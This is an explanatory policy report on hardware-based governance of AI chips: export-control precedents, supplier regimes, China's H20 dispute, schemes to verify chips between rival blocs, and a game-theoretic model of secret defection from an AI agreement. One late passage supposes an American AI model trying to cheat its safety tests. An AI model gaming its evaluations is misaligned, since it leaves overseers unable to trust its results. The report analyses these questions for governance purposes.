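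Distrust spread to products without escrow. The federal advisers who described Brokat's success also reported that European governments and security companies often told customers that every American encryption product had a back door. AI chips already face similar suspicions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that after China summoned Nvidia over possible tracking in H20 chips, the company published its denial in both English and Chinese. Publishing the design of a location check and letting foreign experts test it would answer some of these fears, but it would do less for a buyer whose real objection is to American influence.

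Lost customers can also be hard to win back. The National Research Council warned that once a company has built its business around a particular system, it needs later products to be compatible with that system. Similarly, a customer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's Ascend chips would have to pay to move back to Nvidia. A temporary American rule could therefore keep reducing American sales after its repeal.

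#### Pressure to extend the controls

In 1994 industry executives feared that a voluntary government standard would lead to requirements for private companies. The administration never adopted such requirements, but others in government pushed for them. In September 1997 the director of the FBI, Louis Freeh, told senators that encryption products made in or imported into the United States should have key recovery built in. The House Intelligence Committee later approved a similar amendment, but Congress never enacted it.

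The episode gives some support to the fear that location checks will lead to stronger controls, because officials asked for more once the idea of government access was established. It also shows that Congress can refuse such requests. A law that rules out kill switches, as the Chip Security Act would, protects companies better than an official's promise, but a later Congress could change it.

#### Weak ciphers that outlasted the policy

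The export limits were still causing harm fifteen years after the government relaxed them. Many web servers and browsers had kept the old export ciphers to communicate with older software. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that exploited these ciphers. An attacker on the same network as the user could alter a browser's opening message so that it asked the server for export-grade encryption. The server then offered a 512-bit public key, the maximum under the 1992 rule, and a bug made many browsers accept it even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could break the key in several hours on rented computers, for about $100, and then read or change the user's traffic.

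About a third of secure websites, including the NSA's public site, were vulnerable to FREAK when the researchers announced it. Two months later another team announced Logjam, which used a different kind of 512-bit export key and affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites. Logjam exploited a weakness in how browsers and servers agreed on a cipher, so even a browser without FREAK's bug could be at risk.

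Americans were among the people at risk in 2015, although the export limits were never meant to affect them. Most of the companies involved had no reason to want weak encryption but had left old code in place. An AI chip is likely to have a shorter working life than the protocols behind the web, but its successors may reuse its firmware, and the servers that check its location may keep accepting old, insecure replies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that older chips could keep their weaknesses even if Congress updates the law.

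Congress could reduce this risk by setting an end date for any required feature and requiring chip companies to support its removal. A company can remove a location check with a firmware update if owners install it, but the company cannot remove a circuit that slows or stops the chip.

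## Supplier agreements that began with a few states and widened

Exporters of nuclear, chemical and missile technology got other countries to adopt their rules. They began with groups of seven to fifteen governments, and each group now has at least 35. The United States had less success with its limits on encryption, which never won enough foreign support. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites the nuclear non-proliferation system and the Wassenaar Arrangement as inspirations for controlling AI computing power. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

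| Agreement | Began | Founders | What prompted it | Members now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | 1975 | Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the UK, the US and West Germany | India's nuclear test of 1974 | 48 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, the US and the ten members of the European Community | Iraq's use of chemical weapons | 42 and the EU |
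| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | 1987 | Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the UK, the US and West Germany | The spread of rocket programmes | 35 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 33 countries, including Russia | The end of the Cold War | 42 |

The current membership totals come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (2025), the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement (2026) themselves. All four agreements are voluntary. Members promise to apply common lists and guidelines through their own laws.

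### Seven nuclear exporters

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had sold it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) already required exporters to supply nuclear material and equipment only under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards (inspections and audits). But the treaty did not cover technical know-how, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign it. American officials worried that other exporters would ignore common rules if France could undercut them, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

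Secretary of State Henry Kissinger chose a small, private meeting over a large public one. He told his staff that a new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened America, so others ought to share the work. He and his advisers assumed that the Soviet Union should take part. It was America's main rival, but it had co-sponsored the treaty and been careful with its own nuclear exports.

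France was harder to recruit. Its diplomats feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and France joined only after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus. Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without France. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council* records that all seven countries met in London on 23 April 1975.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) made decisions by consensus, which kept its rules weak. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted full-scope safeguards, which would open all of a buyer's nuclear sites to inspectors, including those without imported equipment, but France refused. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to trace what followed. The group grew to fifteen governments and published its guidelines in 1978, but after a full meeting in September 1977 it did not meet again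 until 1991. Eleven more governments still joined between 1980 and 1990, according to the NSG's own list.

Iraq's secret weapons programme revived the NSG. According to the group's official history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), an unnamed country had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build listed equipment. France had also decided to join the NPT, which removed its earlier objection. In 1992, seventeen years after its first meeting, the NSG adopted full-scope safeguards and a second list for dual-use goods. Another 21 governments have joined since the beginning of 1991, most recently Serbia in 2013.

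Membership offers a say in the rules, information about suspicious buyers and a reputation as a responsible exporter. These benefits probably attracted the later members more than easier access to nuclear goods, since under the guidelines a buyer without nuclear weapons needs full-scope safeguards whether or not it is a member. Argentina, South Africa and Brazil all joined between 1994 and 1996, after ending programmes that were, or had appeared to be, for developing nuclear weapons.

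### Chemical weapons, missiles and the end of COCOM

The Australia Group grew out of controls governments had already adopted separately. In early 1984, UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had bought some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several countries restricted exports of such chemicals, but their rules differed and buyers tried to evade them, according to the Australia Group. Australia therefore proposed a meeting to align the rules, and fifteen countries met in Brussels in June 1985. Joining required little change because they were mostly harmonising controls they already had.

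According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, the United States imposed its own controls on missile technology in 1982 and then persuaded the other six members of the G7 to join a shared missile regime. More than one event prompted the effort. South Korea had tested a ballistic missile in 1978, and India had launched a satellite on its own rocket in 1980.

Pressure and trade brought Russia into the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1995. In 1992 the United States sanctioned the Russian space agency's trading company for selling rocket-engine technology to India. The next year Russia agreed to withhold the technology and follow the MTCR's guidelines. In return it gained access to the market for launching American-made satellites and a part in the International Space Station.

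Prestige mattered more for India, which joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 2016. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) suggests that India may have wanted other members to accept its long-range missiles as legitimate. The MTCR says that membership gives no right to obtain technology from other members.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which the United States and its allies had used since about 1950 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. COCOM's seventeen members closed it in March 1994, and Russia joined the talks on a successor in September 1995, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Members gave up the power to veto one another's sales, as the Arms Control Association notes, and the new agreement named no target. The Soviet Union never joined COCOM,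 and Russia joined the successor only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the West had stopped trying to keep technology from a Soviet bloc.

### What outsiders did in the meantime

While the NSG was idle, Pakistan built centrifuges to enrich uranium, largely from parts that no list covered. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, gave the programme centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company Urenco and used his contacts among Urenco's suppliers to buy what it needed. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

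By 1976, Britain had noticed that Pakistan was looking for inverters, devices that control the frequency of an electric current and have many ordinary industrial uses. According to Stewart, British officials had no meeting of suppliers at which to raise the matter, so they restricted exports themselves and asked other governments individually to do the same. They did not approach the Soviet Union, partly because they feared it would exploit the request politically. Controls spread slowly and unevenly.

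Khan's network later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Some of Libya's centrifuge parts came from a factory in Malaysia, a country outside these supplier groups. But many of Khan's early suppliers were in countries that had signed up to the NSG's guidelines, so stopping them would have required a longer list of controlled goods rather than more members. Controls that cover only finished AI chips have a similar weakness if smugglers can move high-bandwidth memory instead.

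Governments outside the groups also supplied what members would not. China gave Pakistan a nuclear warhead design in the mid-1980s and short-range missiles in the 1990s, according to the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls*. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015) lists Iran and North Korea as other recipients of Chinese technology. North Korea also became a missile exporter.

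Researchers have found it hard to measure how much the regimes slowed proliferation. The MTCR's *Message on the Occasion of the 35th Anniversary* credits the regime with significantly reducing what proliferators can obtain, but the regime is not an impartial judge of its own success. The regime's supporters point to the Condor II, a missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned after members restricted the supply of parts and the United States put pressure on Argentina. But North Korea, Iran and Pakistan went on to build missiles with longer ranges.

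Academic studies suggest that the controls delay nuclear weapons programmes more often than they stop them. Lisa Langdon Koch argued in 2019 that supplier controls had frustrated and delayed such programmes. R. Scott Kemp, who studied centrifuge development in twenty countries, concluded in 2014 that even many developing countries could now make simple centrifuges without foreign help. Both effects are hard to isolate, because few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons, and some that joined the regimes may already have been losing interest in such weapons.

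Delay may be worth more for AI chips than for centrifuges. A country can make a bomb with centrifuges based on designs from the 1960s, so it needs to succeed only once. A chipmaker that takes five years to match today's best chip will still be behind if the leaders keep improving theirs.

### China's record

China long criticised the four groups as cartels meant to preserve the West's technological lead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, pressure from the United States and others led China to take part in some non-proliferation arrangements from 1992, the year it joined the NPT.

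Trade helped too. In 1997 China issued nuclear control lists similar to the NSG's and promised not to start new nuclear cooperation with Iran. President Clinton then certified China's record, which allowed American companies to sell it reactors under an agreement that had been on hold since 1985. According to the DIIS's *Chinese Missile Technology Control*, China pledged in November 2000 not to help any country build missiles that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more. Washington responded by waiving some sanctions and offering to resume considering licences to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets.

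#### Entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group on 26 January 2004 (Kerr and Boese, *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*), and the group admitted it about four months later. China's export rules were already close to the group's, and as a recognised nuclear-weapon state it did not have to accept full-scope safeguards itself. The NTI, in *China Enters Nuclear Suppliers Group*, expected membership to give Beijing a forum for putting its new export policies into practice.

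Disputes continued after China joined the NSG in May 2004. Earlier that month, it had agreed to build a second power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, which did not have the full-scope safeguards required by the group's main rule. China later built more reactors in Pakistan and argued that its earlier agreements covered them, but the United States disagreed. In 2008, the United States had itself persuaded the NSG to allow civil nuclear trade with India, which does not have full-scope safeguards either.

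#### The failed missile bid

China applied to join the MTCR in July 2004, but the members could not agree to admit it when they met in Seoul that October. Arms Control Today's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* quotes an American official saying of the Chinese, "They're not there yet." The United States had imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies in the weeks before the meeting. Members declined to take up the question at their 2005 meeting, and China is still not a member.

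China's missile list was virtually identical to the regime's, so the main problem was how officials applied and enforced the rules. According to the Arms Control Association, they interpreted the military uses of dual-use goods very narrowly when considering licences, and relied mainly on foreign intelligence to find illegal sales. China published almost nothing about how many licences it refused or how many exporters it prosecuted.

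Some American analysts thought admitting China would help. The Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* argued that membership would encourage openness and prevent backsliding. By admitting China, the members who disagreed would have given up their main leverage before seeing its enforcement improve. Because the regime works by consensus, they also could not have expelled China later without its consent.

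#### Copying the lists without joining

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011) states that China borrowed the MTCR's guidelines and annex for its own regulations. China's 2002 list of biological items was identical to the Australia Group's, and its chemical list covered all the equipment on that group's list. China does not belong to the MTCR, the Australia Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement.

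Copying the supplier agreements' rules gave China several benefits of membership with few of the constraints. It could point to its high standards when the United States threatened sanctions, and it alone decided how to apply them. China has also used American methods against the United States. In October 2025 it announced export rules for rare earths that, like the US foreign direct product rule, covered goods made in other countries, though it suspended them a month later.

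Beijing might similarly add location checks to Ascend chips, for instance to track those it exports. China would then govern those chips, but other countries would learn nothing from the checks unless China shared the results in a form they could trust. It would be easier for China to help other countries by copying an export list, because a sale that China actually blocks is blocked no matter who wrote the list.

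#### How consensus limits growth

A country that has joined a group can keep others out. China has resisted India's admission to the NSG since 2016, on the grounds that India has not signed the NPT. Nine EU countries have been waiting to join the MTCR, according to the EU's diplomatic service. The MTCR held no plenary in 2025 because members could not agree on a chair, and the NSG deadlocked over its chair for 2026 before settling on Argentina.

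These quarrels also keep the lists out of date. When members blocked controls on some emerging technologies, several EU governments adopted them nationally, and in September 2025 the EU made them uniform across the bloc. In effect, a smaller group of like-minded countries had started over within the larger one. A chip agreement that admitted China early might face the same trouble sooner, because its technical rules would need updating with every generation of chips.

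### The American ban on foreign bribery

Supplier agreements mostly restrict what members sell to others, but the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 restricted America's own companies while their foreign competitors remained free. That makes it a closer parallel to governing only Western chips. Congress passed it after more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable payments, many of them to foreign officials. The law made it a crime to bribe a foreign official to win business, while companies in several European countries could still deduct such bribes from their taxes.

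American exporters soon complained that they were losing contracts. In the late 1990s the US government said it knew of allegations that foreign companies had used bribes to win about 180 contracts since mid-1994, worth nearly $80 billion. American companies did not bid for all of these contracts and might not have won the others, so the $80 billion does not measure their losses. Economists disagreed about the damage. John Graham found in 1984 that the law had not reduced American exports to countries where bribery was common. James Hines, using other measures, found in 1995 that American business activity in such countries had fallen.

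The United States tried and failed to negotiate a UN agreement in the late 1970s. In 1988 Congress softened parts of the law and asked the president to seek an agreement in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members included most of America's main competitors. Many American companies accepted that Congress would not repeal the law and wanted their rivals to face the same rule, so their complaints now helped the campaign. Corruption scandals in Europe in the 1990s made it harder for governments there to defend foreign bribes. The OECD's members and five other countries adopted a convention in November 1997 that took effect in 1999.

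The convention now has more than forty parties, which review one another's enforcement. China has not joined, although it made bribing foreign officials a crime in 2011. President Trump repeated the original complaint, that the American law put American companies at a disadvantage, when he paused its enforcement in February 2025. The Justice Department resumed enforcement four months later under narrower guidelines.

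The case shows that a country can restrict its own companies for twenty years without ruining its exporters, and then get most competing countries to adopt similar rules. But Germany, France and Japan were allies that depended on American markets and protection, and a lost contract did not threaten anyone's security. If American officials had believed that each bribe brought a rival closer to military superiority, the law might not have survived until 1997.

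### Which conditions hold for AI chips

#### Control of supply

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's founders were the principal nuclear exporters of their time, so countries outside the group had few other suppliers. The United States and its allies are in a similar position with AI chips.

Controls among these suppliers have already been widened successfully once. The United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China on its own in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands, both allies under American pressure, introduced related controls the following year. Agreeing on a common location check with Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea should be no harder, although each government would have to justify any effect on its own companies' sales.

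#### A danger from someone else

Kissinger could invite the Soviet Union because neither superpower wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. China and the United States might likewise want to stop criminals from using AI to attack banks or make a pathogen. But if the purpose is to keep powerful chips from China, COCOM is the better comparison, because a country has no reason to join an agreement designed to hold it back.

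The declared purpose of a one-sided regime therefore affects its later growth. If officials justify location checks entirely as a weapon against China, they would find it difficult to present them later as the start of a shared system. Even if the hardware were the same, Beijing would remember its original purpose.

#### Something that outsiders want

Russia accepted the missile guidelines when it was short of money and wanted to launch satellites. China wants more computing power, but its delay in letting in licensed H200 chips suggests it is more reluctant than Russia was to depend on America. Access to Western chips will also become less attractive as Huawei's improve.

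Nvidia's conditional sales to the Gulf suggest that the offer could work much better with countries that make no advanced AI chips. Bringing such countries in would extend the regime to more territory and make diversion harder, but it would not affect China's own chip production.

#### Rules that cost members little

The NSG's first guidelines covered exports to countries without nuclear weapons, and Stewart found that Britain insisted the guidelines should not affect its own status as a nuclear power. No supplier group has required its leading members to limit their own arsenals. Checks on exported chips would follow this pattern, but a cap on large training runs would limit what the most powerful members could do at home. Among these precedents, only the bribery convention required its main sponsors to restrain their own companies, and it required them to give up something much less valuable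 than a lead in AI.

#### Enough time

The NSG took seventeen years to adopt full-scope safeguards, and the bribery rule took twenty to spread from one country to its main competitors. A chip regime that began in 2027 and developed at the NSG's pace would not have strong rules until 2044. By Ansari's rough guess, the West is likely to have lost its manufacturing leverage years before then.

A shock could speed this up. After Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was discovered in 1991, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) settled in about a year questions it had failed to settle in the 1970s. It could move that quickly partly because it already had guidelines, a first control list and officials who knew the subject. France had also changed its mind for its own reasons. A serious AI accident might give Washington and Beijing a common fear, but a cyberattack that each blamed on the other would more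 likely drive them apart.

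## Whether a one-sided start makes agreement with China easier

Washington can use checks on exported chips even if no other government trusts those checks. An agreement with China would need checks that both governments trust, on chips made in both countries. Early work on Western chips could supply some of the technology, but it could also convince Beijing that chip governance is an American weapon.

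### Targeted and comprehensive deployment

Aarne and Petrie base their plans for such an agreement on the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, in which a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure checks what enters and leaves the AI chip. A targeted deployment covers only chips that cause particular concern, such as those going to a risky country or to data centres that train the most powerful models, while a comprehensive deployment covers every new data-centre AI chip. In either deployment, the processor could just produce evidence or also block computations that break a rule.

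| | Evidence only | Evidence and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | A buyer shows that it has not resold its chips; a developer shows how it trained a model | An exported chip stops working away from its approved site; a model's weights cannot leave a group of trusted chips |
| Comprehensive | Every data centre shows that it is not running a forbidden training run | Every chip refuses a forbidden run, even after someone has smuggled it abroad |

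An export check only has to satisfy American officials. If the United States wants to show China that an American company has stopped a training run, Chinese officials must be confident that nobody in America can fake the record, and the company must be confident that the check will not reveal its secrets. A one-sided regime could run for years without solving either problem.

Globally, governing every new Western chip would still be a targeted deployment. If a data centre accounted for nearly all its work, outsiders could rule out a large secret training run there. They could also match each published model to a declared run. But they would learn nothing about a model trained on ungoverned chips and kept private.

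### Hardware that two rival blocs could trust

If the two sides could not agree on one design, each could supply its own security processor for every chip, and the chip would lock itself if the two processors' outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. Countries on neither side could also rely on the chips, as long as the two sides did not collude.

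Both sides would also have to trust the enclosure that protects the processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for its rival's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open. Swapping the licensing processors in the same way would be dangerous, because a hidden flaw in an American-made processor might let Washington restrict China's chips. Duplication would perhaps raise the overhead from 5 to 10 per cent.

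A sound design can still go wrong in the factory. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors take about one finished device in a thousand for detailed imaging and testing. If someone had altered *n* devices, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>

That gives a 63 per cent chance of detection if 1,000 devices are altered and 95 per cent if 3,000 are, but under 10 per cent if only 100 are. Sampling would therefore protect well against someone training a large model on altered chips, but poorly against someone stealing a model, which might need only one altered chip. Aarne and Petrie would add cameras, inspectors from each bloc at the factory, and random allocation of chips to customers.

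### Registering ungoverned chips

Even a comprehensive agreement would begin with millions of older chips that lacked the feature. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' sales records and any government registers. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen owners to check that they still had their chips and had not assembled them into an undeclared cluster. Some chips could go back for refitting. The register would also cover data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking machines, but probably not consumer GPUs.

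The census should be fairly easy for Western chips, because a few large companies own most of them. For Huawei's Ascend chips, it would depend on the company's records, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that governments can pressure companies to falsify records. They also accept that nobody could prove that a government had no secret data centre.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that detecting hidden chips would be the first part of an agreement to fail as its compute limit was lowered. Of the 4.5 million H100e that Epoch AI could not trace to a named company, it attributed 1.12 million to China. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones. At 40 per cent utilisation, a site of that size could perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> would therefore be very hard to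 police by satellite, and a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> would be easier, though a violator might still exceed it by linking eight such sites.

A government could also report chips as lost while moving them to a secret site. If the missing chips needed regularly renewed licences to keep working, the other members could refuse to renew them, but Ascend chips without this requirement would still work.

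### How Western chips could prepare the way

Engineers would learn what breaks by using the features on Western chips, and chips that have never been tested against dishonest owners are a poor basis for a treaty. But catching smugglers is an easier test than resisting a state that owns the chips and can take them apart in a laboratory. Years of successful location checks would be little evidence that a meter could withstand such an attack.

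A Western design could also become the standard. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to quickly adopt a rough interim standard based on existing technology. Chipmakers often build security features into the rest of their own products, which makes the features hard for a competitor to copy. An open design such as OpenTitan would suit Huawei better, and Chinese engineers could examine it, though they might still worry about a flaw too subtle to find. Aarne and Petrie note that people have suspected the NSA of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, and physical defences are harder to verify than ciphers. China might therefore accept a published design for the software but insist on a jointly developed enclosure.

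The most practical benefit could be a large stock of chips that governments could later switch to agreed rules. Under Aarne and Petrie's scheme, the chips would accept new rules only after every state in a set of major states had signed them. Each version would expire after, say, three months, so owners could not keep using old rules. If the states could not agree on the next version, a majority could extend the current one, so one government could not shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

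Whether Western chips could join such a scheme depends on design choices made years earlier. A chip checks signatures against public keys that the manufacturer installs during assembly. If those keys belong only to American authorities and no one can replace them, the chip cannot require China's consent. Petrie's licensing blocks, which keep the key in permanent memory, would have this problem unless the original authority agreed to share control of its signing key. A chip that could accept new keys would be easier to convert, but it would need strong protection against unauthorised keys.

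Governed chips would also give the West two things to offer. It could sell China better chips in return for evidence of how Chinese companies used them, much as Russia gained access to satellite launches by following the missile guidelines. It could also share evidence about its own developers. If an American model tried to cheat its safety tests in an alarming way, Chinese officials might dismiss a warning as a trick to slow them down, but signed records from the training run would make the warning more credible. Sharing these records would not require China to want American chips, but China would have to trust the hardware that made them.

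### The H20 dispute

China's first official response to location checks was to treat them as a security threat. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker AI chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) linked the summons to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit evidence, but its statement described no specific flaw in the H20.

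Nvidia denied the allegation, with a spokesperson saying its chips had no backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). In August, the company then argued publicly against kill switches. Its denial covered only the chips as they were, so it could not reassure China about what Congress might require next.

Chinese officials had already begun to recommend domestic alternatives. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested Chinese chips and operating systems for people in important confidential jobs. By mid-August the authorities had sent notices to various companies discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*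 (2025).

The proposed checks were only part of the cause of this reaction, although it looks like the one that critics of one-sided governance predict. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after American officials called the chip outdated and said that selling it could limit Huawei's growth. China had also acted against an American chip company before anyone proposed tracking. In 2023 the memory maker Micron failed a Chinese security review, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from it. The backdoor allegation may have given Beijing a convenient public reason for a policy it already favoured.

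Even so, the proposals probably helped the officials who wanted to replace American chips. An earlier switch away from them would weaken the West's offer of better chips and increase demand for ungoverned ones, although memory shortages limit how quickly Huawei can fill the gap. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues, which similarly found that very strict export controls can speed up a rival's own innovation, while very loose ones let smuggling continue.

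#### Official statements in 2026

Chinese officials objected to American chip policy again in 2026, but on broader grounds. In July, lawmakers were preparing to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, responded that the United States should stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). After BIS issued its licence rule for Malaysia and four other countries in November, China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary steps" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

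Neither statement discussed location checks or an agreement to limit AI, but they suggest that Beijing would see a location check mainly as another export control, however little information it collected. Beijing might still cooperate on a different danger, losing control of AI. Aarne and Petrie cite China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative as part of their evidence that governments broadly agree on wanting to avoid this.

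The West could make cooperation with China more plausible by keeping export checks separate from the technology for an agreement. For example, it could use existing software for export checks and develop the hardware for an agreement openly, with Chinese engineers involved from the start. Features that can disable a chip would damage trust the most. Ansari regards American control over these features as a political obstacle that better engineering cannot remove. Several governments could share that control, but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

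### When an agreement would hold

Once both countries had joined, each might be tempted to break the agreement in secret. Aarne and Petrie model this temptation as a simple game between two states or blocs. Each can cooperate by following the rules or defect by secretly breaking them to get ahead in AI. If one side detects a violation, it abandons the rules too, and an open race begins.

The model has three quantities:

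- *W* is the value of winning the race, where 1 is the value of keeping the agreement.
- *p* is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- *q* is the chance that the first side to defect wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The payoffs are then:

| Outcome | First side to defect | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 1 | 1 |
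| One side defects first | *W*(1 − *p*)*q* | *W*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) |

Neither side gains by defecting first as long as:

*W*(1 − *p*)*q* < 1, which is the same as *q* < 1 ÷ [*W*(1 − *p*)]

The table shows how likely the first defector would have to be to win before defecting became worthwhile.

| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Winning worth 1.5 | Winning worth 2 | Winning worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
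| 5% | 70% | 53% | 35% |
| 10% | 74% | 56% | 37% |
| 30% | 95% | 71% | 48% |
| 50% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | 67% |

Aarne and Petrie consider it reasonable to assume that a race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and that winning it is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement. They base the risk on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and they raise the figure because the race they model has no coordination and could also cause a war. On these assumptions, the agreement holds unless a defector has about a three-in-four chance of winning. If winning were worth twice as much as the agreement, a slightly better than even chance would be enough to make defection worthwhile. A state that cared about territory and resources in proportion to their size might value victory at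 2 to 10 times the agreement, so the result depends heavily on how ambitious the two governments are.

#### Evidence against enforcement

An agreement based on evidence alone keeps *q* close to a half, because the other side can respond as soon as it detects a violation. If the chips themselves enforce the rules, a state that secretly finds a way around the enforcement could free its own chips while its rival's remained locked. That would raise its chance of winning and make the agreement less stable. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on evidence to be more stable overall, if the evidence is reliable. But both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips under such an agreement, so its collapse could lead very quickly to a dangerous race.

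If an agreement grew out of a one-sided regime in which Western chips enforced a limit and Huawei's Ascend chips did not, China could break the agreement by starting a training run, while American developers would have to wait for permission to respond. Western chips that recorded their computations without restricting them would be a better starting point.

#### Getting the leader to join

The leading state may be harder to persuade to join an agreement than the one behind. With Aarne and Petrie's figures, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning has an expected payoff of 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an agreement. It would join if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17 per cent, or if its rival offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08. The trailing state's expected payoff from racing is only 0.27. On this account, America's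 large lead in computing power gives China a reason to want an agreement and America a reason to hesitate. If China produced more chips, America would have less reason to hesitate, but China would be in a stronger bargaining position.

#### How much suspicion an agreement could survive

The condition for stability assumes that each side expects the other to keep its word. Suppose *W* is 1.5, *p* is 10 per cent and *q* is 70 per cent. Defecting first is then worth 0.945, slightly less than the 1 each side gets if both cooperate. But a state that cooperates while its rival defects gets only 0.405, whereas each gets 0.675 if both defect at the same time with equal chances of winning. Defecting therefore becomes the better choice for a state that sees more than about a 17 per cent chance that its rival is about to defect.

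Chinese officials who suspected a hidden backdoor could easily reach that level of distrust, and so could American officials who received no evidence from Ascend chips. A one-sided start would make agreement more stable if it produced checks that both sides trusted, but less stable if China responded as it did in the H20 dispute.

#### Limits of the model

Aarne and Petrie point out that states would probably prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74 per cent threshold would fall to 68 per cent. Real violations also vary in seriousness, from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model, and a state might repair some of the damage by accepting stricter inspections for a while.

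The model also wrongly treats the risk of catastrophe as fixed, which implies that no advantage could tempt a state to defect when that risk is high enough. But a state with an overwhelming lead could slow down and take more care, which would reduce the risk and make defection attractive again.

### Development time and the Western lead

The features might arrive too late for any of these routes. Ansari cites an estimate that work begun in 2026 would put them on enough chips between late 2031 and 2034, while the West's manufacturing leverage may fade between about 2032 and 2036. By then other countries may have built their own chip industries, and developers may have learned to spread training across many sites. These dates are scenarios, and the survey does not forecast Chinese output.

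Epoch AI's production forecasts suggest that the West could keep its share of world output for longer than Ansari's earlier date implies. Even in Epoch's optimistic projection, Huawei's output in 2030 is only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, so American and allied governments could still put features into most of the world's new chips.

Their influence over China could fade sooner, because China can stop depending on Western chips long before it can supply everyone else. The number of chips to register would also grow. In the optimistic projection, the chips Huawei makes in 2030 alone have at least seven times the computing power of all the Ascend chips it will have shipped by the end of 2026. That 2030 output would be enough for about 40 simultaneous training runs of 10<sup>27</sup> operations each.

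Starting early with Western chips would save time only on the Western side. If China joined an agreement in 2030 and Huawei began work on the features then, it would finish between about 2035 and 2038 on the same timetable. Huawei could move faster if it could reuse a published design that Western companies had already tested. It would have much less to reuse if the Western features were secret or belonged to Nvidia.

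The two countries could sign an agreement without waiting for new chips. The inspectors, cameras and outside measurements that Koopmanschap and Barten describe could cover declared Ascends from the first day, and any hardware that inspectors could not verify could be switched off. Such an agreement would be more intrusive than one that relied on chip features, because China would have to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres and America would have to accept Chinese ones.
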